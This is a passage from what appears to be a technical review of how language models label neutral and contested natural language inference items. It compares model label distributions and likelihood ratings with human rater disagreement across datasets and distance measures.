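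With captions, the five raters were unanimous on 105 items, split four to one on 68, and were more divided on the remaining 52. More than half of these ordinary neutral items thus had at least one dissenter, even though the instructions reserved entailment for hypotheses that are "definitely true".

The researchers then tested 13 small vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. The models had between 2 and 27 billion parameters and came from recent families such as Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3-VL. On the caption version, their accuracy against the new majority label ranged from 70.1% to 91.4%, with InternVL3.5-4B and Qwen3VL-8B tied for the top score.

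A score of 91.4% is less impressive given that a program that always answered "neutral" could have scored as much as 86%. Four items had no majority label and 31 had moved to entailment, which left at most 190 neutral items among the 221 counted. The score also isn't comparable to the 67% that Llama 3.1 405B scored on SNLI items in ChaosNLI, because those items all had close votes.

The effect of disagreement does carry over. The models were most accurate on items where the raters were unanimous or nearly so, and less accurate where they were more divided.

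One measure of the difference between a model's distribution and the full human distribution was total variation distance, the share of probability that would have to move between labels to make the two equal. On captions, the closest model, InternVL3.5-4B, had an average distance of 0.185, and the furthest, Qwen3VL-2B, had 0.337. Their Jensen-Shannon distances (the square root of JSD) were 0.244 and 0.377.

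Some of this distance comes from the small number of raters. Suppose 80% of all readers would choose neutral on an item and 20% entailment. The shares among five randomly chosen readers will differ from these by 0.13 on average, so even a model that gave exactly 80% and 20% would appear to be off by that much. Five votes can show that people disagree about an item, but only roughly how much.

Most of the models also concentrated their probability on one label more than the raters concentrated their votes. On a scale from 0 (everything on one label) to 1 (an even spread), the human votes on captions had an average entropy of about 0.30. Ten of the 13 models had lower values. Qwen3VL-8B, one of the two most accurate, had 0.027, which means it put nearly all of its probability on one label almost every time.

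The models' uncertainty also correlated only weakly with people's. Riedler and colleagues ranked the items by the entropy of each model's probabilities and compared this ranking with two human rankings, one based on how much the raters disagreed and the other on how unsure they felt. The median correlation was 0.235 on captions and 0.147 on photos, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. Each human figure is based on five people, so sampling noise lowers these correlations, and the true ones are probably somewhat higher.

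The raters felt fairly sure even when they disagreed. Their average confidence was 5.39 out of 6 on unanimous items and 4.67 on items where they split three to two. Riedler and colleagues take this as a sign that people can disagree because they confidently interpret an item in different ways, rather than because they are all unsure.

One example supports this reading but also shows its limits. The premise describes a dog playing with a football, and the hypothesis is that the dog is happy. Two raters chose entailment because a dog at play is most likely happy. The other three chose neutral because it is hard to say whether a dog is happy. All five kept their labels when they saw the photo. But the raters were reporting confidence in the label, not in the hypothesis. A rater can be quite certain that "neutral" is correct and still think the dog is probably happy. As with the woman wearing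 headphones, the raters may disagree only about how likely a hypothesis must be to count as entailed.

### When contradiction is harder than neutral

When the premises were photos, contradictions replaced neutral items as the main problem, and all 13 models did worst on them. Overall accuracy dropped to between 45.2% and 61.8%. The models got 81% to 100% of the entailed items right, 42% to 84% of the neutral ones and only 4% to 42% of the contradicted ones. They often answered entailment or neutral when people could see that the hypothesis was false. Riedler and colleagues conclude that these models recognise visual evidence for a statement more reliably than visual evidence against it.

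On 81 items that people labelled neutral when they saw the photo, every model was still less accurate with the photo than with the caption, by between 12 and 42 percentage points.

The extra detail in a photo did not increase agreement among the raters either. Disagreement fell on 63 items and rose on 85, and the average change was too small to distinguish from zero. For the caption "A man, a gun, and a dog", all five raters agreed that the hypothesis "A hunter is posing with his dog" was neutral. After they saw the photo, two chose contradiction because the man was shooting rather than posing, one chose entailment because he was clearly hunting, and two stayed with neutral. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski had found much the same with longer texts.

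### Over-entailment in finance, law and mathematics

When models fail on neutral items in text, the error is often over-entailment, which means labelling a hypothesis as entailed when the premise only makes it plausible. The premise *P* doesn't entail the hypothesis *H*, but *P* together with some unstated assumption *A* does, and the model answers as if *A* were given.

*FinNLI* (Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest figures. Its premises come from annual reports, regulatory filings and transcripts of calls with investors. Two language models, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B, wrote the hypotheses. Three annotators with finance backgrounds then labelled each pair under the logical definition of entailment.

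Llama 3.1 70B had the best overall score of the models tested. Of the 490 neutral items with hypotheses written by GPT-4, it labelled 236 correctly and called 209 entailed. Of the 505 with hypotheses written by Llama itself, it labelled 272 correctly and called 195 entailed. It rarely made the opposite error, calling 89 of 1,361 entailed items neutral.

The way the researchers built the test set probably inflates this imbalance. When they asked language models to write entailed hypotheses, the experts agreed that the hypothesis was entailed only 54% of the time for GPT-4 and 75% for Llama. Many of the rest were labelled neutral because the model had added details that weren't in the premise. The neutral class therefore includes sentences that a language model wrote as entailments, so it is unsurprising when a language model labels them as entailments again. The researchers also deliberately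 included many items on which an older NLI model disagreed with the intended label.

In *Know Your Limits*, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) found over-entailment in models explicitly instructed to avoid it. They used formal logic to relabel 400 items from ContractNLI, a dataset based on real non-disclosure agreements.

The prompt specified strict entailment rather than "general plausibility or likely interpretation", but all five models still labelled neutral items as entailed more often than they labelled entailed items as neutral. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the newest of the five, made the first error on 20.3% of all items and the second on 2.5%. About 48% of the items were neutral, so it labelled roughly two in five of those as entailed. Llama 3.1 8B did so for more than three in five. DeepSeek-V3.2 had the closest error rates, at 12.1% and 9.8% of all items.

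However, the direction of the errors depended on the procedure. In another condition, each model first translated the premise and hypothesis into logical formulas, then gave the answer that a logic-checking program would return. Claude's accuracy rose from 63.1% to 83.0%, and its two error rates were nearly even, at 8.9% and 6.5%. DeepSeek and OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B switched from labelling too many items as entailed to labelling too few. DeepSeek called neutral items entailed on 2.9% of the whole set and entailed items neutral on 26.2%, and its overall accuracy fell.

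(The improvement in Claude's accuracy doesn't show that it was following the formulas. When Wang and colleagues ran the actual program, every model turned out to have given some answers that the formulas didn't support.)

The direction also depends on who wrote the hypotheses. de Paiva, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Math Natural Language Inference*, took sentences from research abstracts in category theory, a branch of abstract mathematics. Three team members wrote 279 hypotheses, a third of them neutral. Ten models from 2023 and 2024 labelled between 48% and 85% of the neutral pairs correctly, and most did better on the other two labels. The researchers also had GPT-4 write hypotheses, and tested nine of the models on 89 of these.

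This table shows what models answered on items with a neutral label:

| Subject | Writer of the hypotheses | Model tested | Answered neutral (%) | Answered entailment (%) | Answered contradiction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | GPT-4 | Llama 3.1 70B | 48 | 43 | 9 |
| Finance | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 70B | 54 | 39 | 8 |
| Mathematics | People | GPT-4 | 69 | 11 | 20 |
| Mathematics | People | Llama 3 | 48 | 16 | 35 |
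| Mathematics | GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 59 | 41 | 0 |
| Mathematics | GPT-4 | Llama 3 | 48 | 52 | 0 |

When people wrote the hypotheses, GPT-4 and Llama 3 mislabelled neutral items as contradictions about twice as often as they mislabelled them as entailments. When GPT-4 wrote them, both models' only error on neutral items was to label them as entailments. GPT-4 did this for 41% of its own neutral hypotheses.

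One of the human-written pairs suggests why. The premise is that an object is known to have a property in a special case, the "nilpotent" one, and the hypothesis is that the object is not known to have it. Models tended to ignore the special case, treat the hypothesis as a denial of the premise, and answer contradiction. GPT-4 probably wrote fewer hypotheses of this kind and more that plausibly extend the premise, as it did in the finance set.

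The labels on GPT-4's pairs are also less reliable. De Paiva and colleagues scored the models against GPT-4's intended labels, but for 15 of the 89 pairs, none of their mathematicians agreed with that label. Some of the apparent over-entailment on these pairs may therefore be correct.

### Reasoning errors and shared readings

A single expert label doesn't show whether a model that predicts entailment too often has reasoned badly or has read the sentence as many people would. Magomere and colleagues describe a neutral item from a regulatory filing. The premise is that a company's general partner will continue to be "economically prudent", and the hypothesis is that the partner will prioritise cost-effective decisions to ensure long-term financial sustainability. They consider the item neutral because prudence doesn't guarantee that such decisions will be a priority.

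That is correct by their definition. Yet the item they use to introduce the task pairs a premise about a company with stable cash flow, a shrinking market share and rising costs with the hypothesis that it is "likely facing increasing financial pressure". They label this one entailment, reasoning that people who understand financial risk would draw the conclusion. In both cases, the reader infers something that the description makes probable. Experts may have good reasons to treat the two differently, but a layperson could easily accept both inferences or neither.

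If 100 people judged the item about prudence and 95 chose neutral, the model's answer would look like a plain mistake. If 66 chose entailment, as on the Liddy item, the model would agree with the majority. Both outcomes are compatible with the expert label, and the model's answer counts as the same error either way.

The expert studies collected some evidence of disagreement. Magomere and colleagues separated the 2,401 items on which all three experts agreed and felt confident from the other 903. Llama 3.1 70B's F1 score across all three labels was 82.5 on the first group and 67.2 on the second. The researchers also read 60 of the model's errors and judged 44% of the items ambiguous and 56% clear mistakes by the model. Doubtful items thus account for a good part of the errors, but the model also failed on many items that the experts found easy.

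In the legal study, two annotators trained in formal reasoning agreed on 81% of items. Most of their disagreements were between entailment and neutral, where the models also made most of their errors. A logician settled the disputed cases, so each has a definite label, but the scores don't reflect the annotators' disagreement.

Agreement among experts is an uncertain guide to how other readers would answer. The finance annotators agreed very closely, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.88, compared with 0.60 for the neutral label in SNLI. They shared professional training and a written rule, both of which make people's answers more alike. Their high agreement shows that they could apply the rule consistently, but not that readers without the rule would give the same answers.

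Wang and colleagues' relabelling shows how much measured accuracy can depend on the labelling rule alone. They moved 71 items from entailment to neutral and only 14 the other way. In one of the neutral items, a contract covers all information "regardless of the way or form in which it is disclosed or recorded", and the hypothesis is that confidential information may include verbally conveyed information. Most lawyers would presumably accept this inference, but under strict logic it is neutral because the premise does not state that speech is a way of disclosing information. A model's answer of entailment is therefore right by the original labels and wrong by the new ones.

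Experts can also overlook a reading. In one pair from the mathematics set, the premise is that magnetic monopoles (hypothetical particles with a single magnetic pole) form a certain kind of group, and the hypothesis is the same claim about "monopoles". The mathematicians chose neutral because the result covers only the magnetic kind, while the models labelled the pair entailment. But physicists often use "monopole" as shorthand for "magnetic monopole", and anyone who reads it that way will also choose entailment.

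Researchers can avoid the problem by using items whose labels they can prove. *Exploring Reasoning Biases in Large Language Models Through Syllogism* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 on 790 arguments with two premises and a conclusion. In one neutral item, the premises are "some canines are pets" and "some pets are smart", and the conclusion is "some canines are smart". The conclusion is true, but it doesn't follow from the premises, because the smart pets might all be cats. GPT-4 got 50% of the neutral items right, compared with 85% of the entailments and 94% of the contradictions. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised the neutral score to 62%.

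Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, found a similar weakness with sentences that repeat the premise's words. "The authors in front of the senators contacted the artists" contains the words "the senators contacted the artists", but a competent reader would not conclude that the senators contacted anyone. On items of this type, Google's Gemini Pro recognised 89% of the true entailments but only 49% of the false ones. GPT-4 recognised 96% and 74%.

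Both studies used models from 2023, so they are weak evidence of what current systems can do. They do show that some over-entailment is faulty reasoning, because the models' answers to these items are wrong on any sensible reading, and would be wrong even if most people gave them. On a multiple-choice version of the syllogism test, 440 people averaged 53%, while GPT-4 scored 95% on the same problems in Japanese.

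## How far model label distributions lie from human ones

Researchers use several measures of the distance between a model's probabilities for the three labels and the share of people who chose each label. A result is hard to interpret without knowing the measure and the score a blind guess would get.

### Three measures, worked on the Liddy item

Entropy, which Madaan and colleagues used to sort items by disagreement, has this formula for a distribution *p*:

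H(p) = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

With three labels, the maximum entropy is about 1.58 bits. The Liddy votes (66 entailment, 32 neutral, 2 contradiction) have an entropy of 1.03 bits. Entropy ignores which label received which share, so a model that gave 66% to contradiction and 2% to entailment would match the raters' entropy exactly, even though it favoured the label they chose least.

The formula for total variation distance is:

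TV(p, q) = ½ Σᵢ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

The distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no label in common. If a model's probabilities for the Liddy item are 60%, 35% and 5%, the distance is 0.06, because moving six percentage points to entailment would make the model's distribution match the human one.

Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) is the square of the Jensen-Shannon distance that Nie and colleagues used. It averages how far each distribution lies from the midpoint between them and, with base-2 logarithms, also runs from 0 to 1. If a model is certain of entailment, the midpoint between its distribution (1, 0, 0) and the raters' (0.66, 0.32, 0.02) is (0.83, 0.16, 0.01). The raters' term is 0.66 log₂(0.66/0.83) + 0.32 log₂ 2 + 0.02 log₂ 2, or 0.12, and the model's term is log₂(1/0.83), or 0.27. The JSD is their average, 0.20.

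The same calculation for other predictions gives:

| Model's prediction for the Liddy item | Total variation | JSD | Square root of JSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% entailment, 35% neutral, 5% contradiction | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| One third each | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| Certain of entailment | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| Certain of neutral | 0.68 | 0.47 | 0.69 |
| Certain of contradiction | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.96 |

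The item's original label is neutral. By JSD, a model fully confident in neutral would be more than twice as far from the raters as one fully confident in entailment, which the benchmark counts as wrong. A model fully confident in contradiction, which two in a hundred raters chose, would be farther still.

The even split is also closer to the raters than certainty in the label most of them chose. It scores well on ChaosNLI because the items are mostly contested. On an item where everybody chooses entailment, the even split would have a JSD of 0.46, while certainty in entailment would score a perfect 0. A program can output one third for each label without reading the sentences, so the even split is an important baseline, and the best MNLI model tested by Nie and colleagues did poorly by failing to beat it.

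### One abbreviation for several numbers

Papers use "JSD" for different quantities. Madaan and colleagues report the Jensen-Shannon divergence. *Can Large Language Models Capture Dissenting Human Voices?* (Lee, An and Thorne, 2023) and *SHALA-LLM* report its square root, the Jensen-Shannon distance. *GAIN* (2026), a benchmark that compares people's and models' decisions to follow or break a norm, reports 1 − JSD, so higher is better. Some software uses natural logarithms, which give a divergence about 31% smaller than base-2 logarithms do.

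A model that is certain of entailment on the Liddy item could thus have a published score of 0.20, 0.44, 0.80 or (with natural logarithms) 0.14. Readers can convert between these scores for a single item but not for a dataset average, because the square root of an average is not the average of the square roots. Total variation has fewer variants, although some authors omit the factor of ½ and so report twice the distance.

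### How the method of asking changes the distance

Lee and colleagues compared models from 2022 and 2023 with the ChaosNLI votes. The label distributions of GPT-3, the largest model they tested at 175 billion parameters, were further from the human votes on every part of ChaosNLI than those of RoBERTa-large, a 355-million-parameter model trained on NLI labels. Size alone evidently didn't help, though Madaan and colleagues later found that Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) fell with size within newer model families.

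The method of extracting a distribution could matter as much as the model. Lee and colleagues compared two methods on 300 ChaosNLI items. Stable Vicuna, an open chat model, had an average distance from the human distributions of 0.328 when they read its answer-token probabilities and 0.504 when they sampled 100 answers to the same kind of prompt. For OPT-IML-Max, another open model, the distances were 0.273 and 0.280.

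Lee and colleagues also found that the models fitted the votes worst on the items where people disagreed most. This is partly arithmetic, because even a model that always gives the majority label with certainty has a total variation distance equal to the share of people who chose another label, and that share grows with disagreement. Riedler and colleagues tested 13 models, and all of them were further from the raters when the premise was a photo than when it was a caption.

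For *SIMBENCH* (2025), Hu, Baumann and colleagues gave 45 models multiple-choice questions from 20 datasets, including ChaosNLI, and compared the models' distributions with those of the original participants. Their score is 100 for a perfect match and 0 for a uniform guess:

S = 100 × (1 − TV(human, model) / TV(human, uniform))

In practice they average the denominator over each dataset, because it would be zero on a question where people split evenly. For the Liddy item alone, the formula gives −4 to a model certain of entailment.

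The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8 overall, and ten of the 45 models scored below zero. These totals are weak evidence about neutral items, because only 500 of the 7,167 questions about general populations come from ChaosNLI. The others include questions from opinion surveys and personality tests, and moral dilemmas. Letting models reason more made little difference to the overall score.

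Most chat models have gone through instruction tuning, extra training that teaches them to follow requests. Hu and colleagues read the token probabilities of several tuned models and also asked the models to estimate what percentage of the group would choose each option. For every model, the stated percentages were closer to the human shares than the token probabilities were, often by a wide margin. A tuned model can evidently estimate a split that its own answer probabilities don't reflect.

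Instruction tuning helped by up to 40 points on questions where people agreed. The benefit shrank steadily as disagreement rose and became a loss once entropy passed about 80% of its maximum. The Liddy item is below that point, at 65%. Hu and colleagues attribute the loss to training that rewards a single best answer. However, they scored untuned models on token probabilities and tuned ones on stated percentages, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training.

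### What 32 models are worth in human votes

Another way to get a distribution is to poll many models. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026), Li, Yu and Li gave 1,000 items from each of the three parts of ChaosNLI to 32 models from ten companies. The models included Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash and two versions of GPT-5.6. Each model labelled each item once, with output randomness set to zero. If 24 of the 32 models chose entailment, entailment's share was 0.75.

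On the MNLI items, the newer models matched the human majority 66% of the time on average, with a range of 60% to 72%. These scores are not much better than the 69.7% Llama 3.1 405B scored on the full set, although Llama had worked examples in its prompt and the newer models had none. On SNLI, the newer models averaged 81% and the best reached 85%, well above the older models' scores.

To judge the panel's distribution, Li and colleagues asked how many randomly chosen people would come equally close to the full set of 100 votes. They used squared error, which adds up the squared differences between the panel's share and the human share for each label. If *hᵢ* is the human share for label *i*, a sample of *m* independent human votes has an expected squared error of

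(1 − Σᵢ hᵢ²) / m

For the Liddy item, the numerator is 1 − (0.66² + 0.32² + 0.02²), or 0.46. One person's vote therefore has an expected error of 0.46, and ten people's votes together have an expected error of 0.046. Li and colleagues average the numerator over all items to get *J*, and average the panel's actual squared error to get *E*. The panel's effective size is then

ν = J / E

If all 32 models answered entailment on the Liddy item, their squared error would be 0.22, and the panel would be equivalent to 0.46/0.22, or 2.1, human votes, as would a single model that gave the same answer. If all 32 answered neutral, which is the benchmark's label, the panel would be equivalent to half a vote.

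The label shares among the actual panel of 32 recent models were about as close to the human shares as those from 2.3 randomly chosen human votes on MNLI, 3.8 on SNLI and 3.4 on αNLI, which has no neutral option.

### Why more models barely help

When people vote independently, their departures from the group's distribution tend to cancel out. Models' errors overlap, and the overlap stays however many models vote. For *m* models drawn at random from the pool, the expected squared error is

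E(m) = c + (w − c)/m

Here *w* is the average squared error of one model, and *c* measures how far two different models err in the same direction on the same items. Only the second term shrinks as the panel grows. On MNLI, the published figures imply that *c* is about 0.19 and *w* about 0.43, which gives:

| Number of votes | Expected squared error, models | Expected squared error, people |
|---|---|---|
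| 1 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 32 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| No limit | 0.19 | 0 |

So one model is about as informative as one person, but the next few models add much less than the next few people would. Even an unlimited panel of models of the same kind would be worth only about 2.4 human votes on MNLI and 4.0 on SNLI. Doubling the panel to 64 models would add only 0.04 of a vote on MNLI and 0.12 on SNLI.

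Choosing models with different errors works better than adding more models. The five most accurate models on MNLI were worth 2.1 votes. When Li and colleagues replaced two of them with GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Haiku 4.5, which ranked 18th and 24th for accuracy, the new five were worth 2.5 votes, more than the whole panel of 32. However, they picked these models using the same items on which they measured the gain, so the gain may be smaller on new items.

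A group of models can have a low effective size even if each model understands the sentences. Thirty-two models that always picked the majority label would have perfect accuracy, but on the Liddy item they would be worth only 2.1 votes, because none of them would give the neutral label that some people chose. Some of the shared error comes from asking each model for only one label, and the rest comes from items where many models miss the majority label together. All 32 models missed it on 38 of the 1,000 MNLI items.

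The average difference between the panel's shares and the human shares accounts for 11.3% of the squared error on MNLI and 4.8% on SNLI, so the panel's overall use of neutral was within about 12 percentage points of the raters' on MNLI and 5 on SNLI. Li and colleagues don't report whether it was higher or lower. Most of the error varied from item to item, so correcting every item by the same amount would remove little of it.

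Errors that models share may lean toward contradiction, based on an earlier panel. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models on 1,000 MNLI items and found 51 items on which all nine missed the majority label. In 51% of the errors on those items, the model wrongly answered contradiction, though contradiction was the majority label on only 16.5% of the whole sample. Over-entailment, the typical error in the finance and legal studies, therefore can't explain most of these failures.

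Models' second choices also seem to resemble people's. Li and colleagues changed the order of the labels in the prompt, which made some models switch answers. When a model switched from the majority label on an MNLI item, its new answer was the raters' second most popular label 90% of the time. Much of this agreement could arise if models always switched to a common runner-up, such as neutral. Still, recording only one label per model would not reveal any such second choice.

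### Asking a model to predict the raters

Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, asked GPT-5.6 Terra, which was also on Li and colleagues' panel, to predict the full distribution of annotators' labels for each of the 3,113 NLI items in ChaosNLI. Its predictions had an average total variation distance of 0.229 from the human distributions.

To estimate how much the human votes vary by chance, Lail split each item's 100 votes into two random halves. The halves differed by 0.079 on average, and the model's error was about three times this. A perfect prediction of the wider population would differ from the human votes by slightly less than 0.079, because only the votes would contain sampling noise.

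The human votes also include mistakes, but probably too few to explain the gap. Zhou and colleagues checked 100 MNLI items from ChaosNLI by hand and found that only four had more than ten clearly wrong votes, and none had more than 16.

Lail also estimated that each of the model's predictions should count as about five human labels when combined with real votes. Li and colleagues' whole panel of 32 models was equivalent to fewer labels than that on both NLI parts, which suggests that asking one model for percentages can reveal more about disagreement than asking 32 models for a label each. The comparison is rough, because Lail fitted a statistical model to the votes while Li and colleagues compared squared errors.

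GPT-5.6 Terra's average confidence in its predictions was 90.3 out of 100. This confidence was only weakly related to their accuracy. The rank correlation between confidence and error was −0.13, whereas a reliable confidence score would have a correlation close to −1.

A separate experiment by Lail used 500 imaginary three-sided dice whose true probabilities were known exactly. The model read a description of each die and predicted the results of 100 rolls. With no useful information, its average confidence was 90.9. When the description added only that the die was weighted, confidence fell to 0.4, although the predictions were about as inaccurate as before. With a detailed description, the predictions were almost perfect, but confidence averaged just 14.8. The model may have interpreted the question differently from one description to the next (an even split is the best available guess about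 an unknown die). Either way, its stated confidence did not track the accuracy of its predictions. Lail tested only one model, with one style of prompt.

The spread of a predicted distribution is just as hard to interpret. An even split may be a prediction that people will disagree, or it may reflect too little evidence to predict their labels. Lail calls the first kind of uncertainty aleatoric, meaning it belongs to the item, and the second epistemic, meaning more evidence would reduce it. On ChaosNLI, the entropy of the model's predictions had a rank correlation of only 0.11 with their error.

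Lail's method uses the model's predictions and any existing human labels to isolate epistemic uncertainty, then sends the items with the most of it to people for more labels. When a tenth of the items were selected, this removed 83% more error than selecting by entropy. But choosing the items with the fewest existing labels worked about as well, so the result doesn't show that the method can detect epistemic uncertainty.

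### Unsure raters and divided raters

All these distances treat the human shares as the target, although very different groups of raters could have produced the Liddy votes. Lail's model of a group makes the problem explicit. Each rater *a* has a personal probability πₐ of giving each label, and the group's distribution is the average of these:

p = Σₐ wₐ πₐ

where *wₐ* is the rater's weight in the group. The average is the same whether every rater has a personal 66% chance of answering entailment, 32% neutral and 2% contradiction, or each rater is certain and the group divides in those proportions. A model that predicted 66, 32 and 2 would have a distance of zero from both groups.

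Asking the same people again could distinguish raters who are each unsure from raters who are sure but disagree with one another. With label shares of 66%, 32% and 2%, unsure raters who answered afresh each time would repeat their first label only 54% of the time (0.66² + 0.32² + 0.02²), whereas raters who were sure would always repeat theirs. ChaosNLI records one vote per person on each item, so even a perfect match with its label shares can't show whether a model reproduces individual doubt or only the division of opinion.

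## Likelihood ratings from people and from models

Likelihood ratings allow a more direct comparison of graded judgement than votes do. Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026), in *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*, collected ratings for 210 everyday inferences from at least 25 people per inference and from eight recent models.

### How people rated the items

The items come from COPA, a 2011 test of common-sense reasoning. Each item describes a situation and offers two possible causes or effects, one more plausible than the other. In one item, there is a drought, and either the crops perished or the water became contaminated. Kamath and colleagues took 105 items about effects and split each into two pairs of premise and hypothesis, so that people judged the two effects separately. They left out items about causes because people estimate the likelihood of causes in more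 complicated ways.

The resulting dataset, ProbCOPA, has no NLI labels, but nearly all of it would be neutral under the logical definition of entailment. COPA's writers meant both alternatives to be at least slightly plausible, so few if any hypotheses strictly follow from their premises or contradict them.

The raters were 328 native English speakers from the UK, the US and Canada, who each judged up to 30 items on a slider. A guide under the slider matched numbers with words, such as 16–34 with "unlikely", 50 with "totally even chance" and 66–84 with "likely". Participants first worked through five practice examples. In one, it had rained heavily overnight, and the hypothesis was that the pavement was not fully dry in the early morning. Anyone who rated this too low had to move the slider to between 66 and 99.

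This training probably reduced differences in how people used the scale, which Chew and colleagues model as the habit term ρ. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski had rescaled each person's ratings to remove these differences, but Kamath and colleagues kept the raw numbers. They argue that someone who never goes above 95 has chosen not to call anything certain, and that the data should preserve this choice.

The ratings were highly repeatable. Thirty new people rated 30 of the items, and another thirty rated the same items with slightly different wording. The two new sets of mean ratings had rank correlations of 0.98 and 0.97 with the original means, and neither set's distribution differed significantly from the original.

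Over the whole dataset, people's ratings peaked near the bottom, middle and top of the scale, with many in between. On individual items, they usually formed a single peak. Kamath and colleagues tested each item statistically for multiple peaks and found no evidence of a second one, in contrast to some items in older NLI datasets. They conclude that people were not interpreting these sentences in fundamentally different ways. But with 30 ratings or fewer per item, the test can easily miss a small second group.

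People agreed most closely on items they considered very likely or very unlikely, and their ratings varied most on items with a median near the middle. Part of this pattern comes from the scale, since ratings near 0 or 100 can spread in only one direction. The scale still allows everyone to choose a number near 50, but no item in ProbCOPA showed close agreement on a medium likelihood, as in the earlier example of ten raters who all put the chance of rain between 55 and 65.

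People also took longer to answer items with more spread (rank correlation 0.31). Kamath and colleagues take this as evidence that the spread reflects how hard an item is to judge and is not just noise.

### Measuring spread and distance

To measure the spread of the ratings on an item, Kamath and colleagues used differential entropy, a version of entropy for continuous quantities:

h = −∫ f(x) log f(x) dx

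Here f(x) is the density of ratings at the point *x* on the scale. If ratings are spread evenly over a range *w* points wide, the entropy is log *w*. With natural logarithms, the entropy is 3.0 for ratings spread evenly from 40 to 60 and 4.6 for ratings spread evenly over the full scale. If nearly all the ratings fall within a range less than one point wide, the entropy is negative.

Entropy doesn't always match the everyday idea of disagreement. Suppose half of the raters answer between 0 and 5 and the other half between 95 and 100. Their ratings cover only ten points, so the entropy is log 10, or 2.3. That is lower than for the raters between 40 and 60, although the divided group has a standard deviation of about 48, compared with 6 for the raters in the middle. Kamath and colleagues chose entropy partly for this property. It would be a poor way to find opposed camps, but ProbCOPA seems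 to have few of them.

To compare people's ratings with a model's, they used Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that ratings would have to move along the scale to turn one set into the other. When both sets contain *n* ratings, one can sort each set from lowest to highest, pair them off in order and average the gaps:

W = (1/n) Σᵢ |xᵢ − yᵢ|

Unlike Jensen-Shannon divergence, this measure accounts for how far apart two answers are. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that moving a survey answer from "strongly agree" to "agree" adds less to the distance than moving it to "strongly disagree".

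Suppose five people rate an item 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70:

| Model's five ratings | Gap between medians | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|
| 50, 50, 50, 50, 50 | 0 | 12 |
| 60, 70, 80, 90, 100 | 30 | 30 |
| 80, 80, 80, 80, 80 | 30 | 30 |

A model that always answers 50 matches the people's median but has a distance of 12 because its ratings don't vary. A model whose ratings range from 60 to 100 varies exactly as much as the people do, and a model that always answers 80 doesn't vary, but both have a distance of 30. A large distance therefore doesn't show whether a model's typical rating is wrong, its spread is wrong, or both.

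### How models rated the items

The models were Gemini 3, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast, DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.6. All are reasoning models, which generate intermediate text before they answer. Each model rated every item 30 times, each time giving a likelihood from 0 to 100 in its written answer. The prompt included the same guide to the numbers that people saw, but no practice examples.

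The models' ratings clustered near the two ends of the scale, and few indicated medium likelihood. GPT-5 had the least extreme ratings but still rarely gave a number in the very middle. The models' medians were similar to people's on items that people thought very likely or very unlikely, but much less similar on items in between. The second group of people came close to the original medians along the whole scale.

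Wasserstein distance showed the same pattern. For all eight models, it was largest on items in the middle of the human scale, while the distance between the two groups of people was about the same across the scale. The models' ratings almost always varied less than people's, and Gemini 3's varied less on all 210 items.

Models can give numbers near 50 for a phrase like "even chance", so an inability to use the middle of a scale can't explain why they gave such numbers much less often than people on ProbCOPA. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models, including GPT-5.5, to turn eleven probability expressions into numbers. On average, the models ranked the expressions in the same order as people do, and they put "even chance" at 50 with almost no variation. They put "possible" at about 51. The human average for "possible" is about 37, although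 individual answers tend to be near 0 or near 50.

Kamath and colleagues read 100 of the models' reasoning texts and found that 90 considered alternative outcomes. For example, when the premise was about a flat bicycle tyre and the hypothesis was that the owner pumped air into it, Kimi K2's text mentioned that the owner might replace the tube or take the bicycle to a shop. Despite these grounds for doubt, the models' final ratings were usually well away from the middle of the scale.

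Models tended to generate longer reasoning on items that people disagreed about. The rank correlation between reasoning length and the entropy of the human ratings was 0.50 for Gemini 3, 0.36 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.30 for GPT-5, but only 0.18 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.14 for GLM-4.6. Length was a poorer guide to how long people took to answer, with no model's correlation above 0.25. These correlations don't show that the reasoning text determines the rating. Researchers can test that more directly by swapping one reasoning text for another.

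### Attempts to make the ratings more human

Kamath and colleagues then tried several ways of bringing the models closer to people, using the 30 items that the second group had rated.

One was to raise the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. If a model gives option *i* the probability pᵢ, sampling at temperature τ changes this to

pᵢ^(1/τ) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/τ)

Suppose a model gives a 60% probability to the rating 80, 30% to the rating 20 and 10% to the rating 50. At a temperature of 2, these become about 47%, 33% and 19%. The ratings are more varied, but 50 remains the least likely of the three at any temperature. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) makes the general point that temperature can't fully correct a distribution whose options are in the wrong order. This holds less strictly for reasoning models, because temperature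 also changes the reasoning text, which may lead to a different number.

Higher temperatures made the ratings more varied and brought some models closer to people. But many responses turned into long strings of random text before the ratings became as varied as people's.

Asking the models to play different people worked little better. Each model rated every item 30 times, with a different persona each time, such as a 23-year-old barista in Ottawa or a 58-year-old factory worker in Detroit. Other personas described personality traits. Some models' ratings became slightly more varied, but none matched the spread of human ratings.

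Kamath and colleagues also found no statistically significant difference between any model's median ratings at low and high reasoning effort on any item. With 30 ratings per setting, the comparison could have missed small shifts, but it would probably have shown a general move from the extremes towards the middle.

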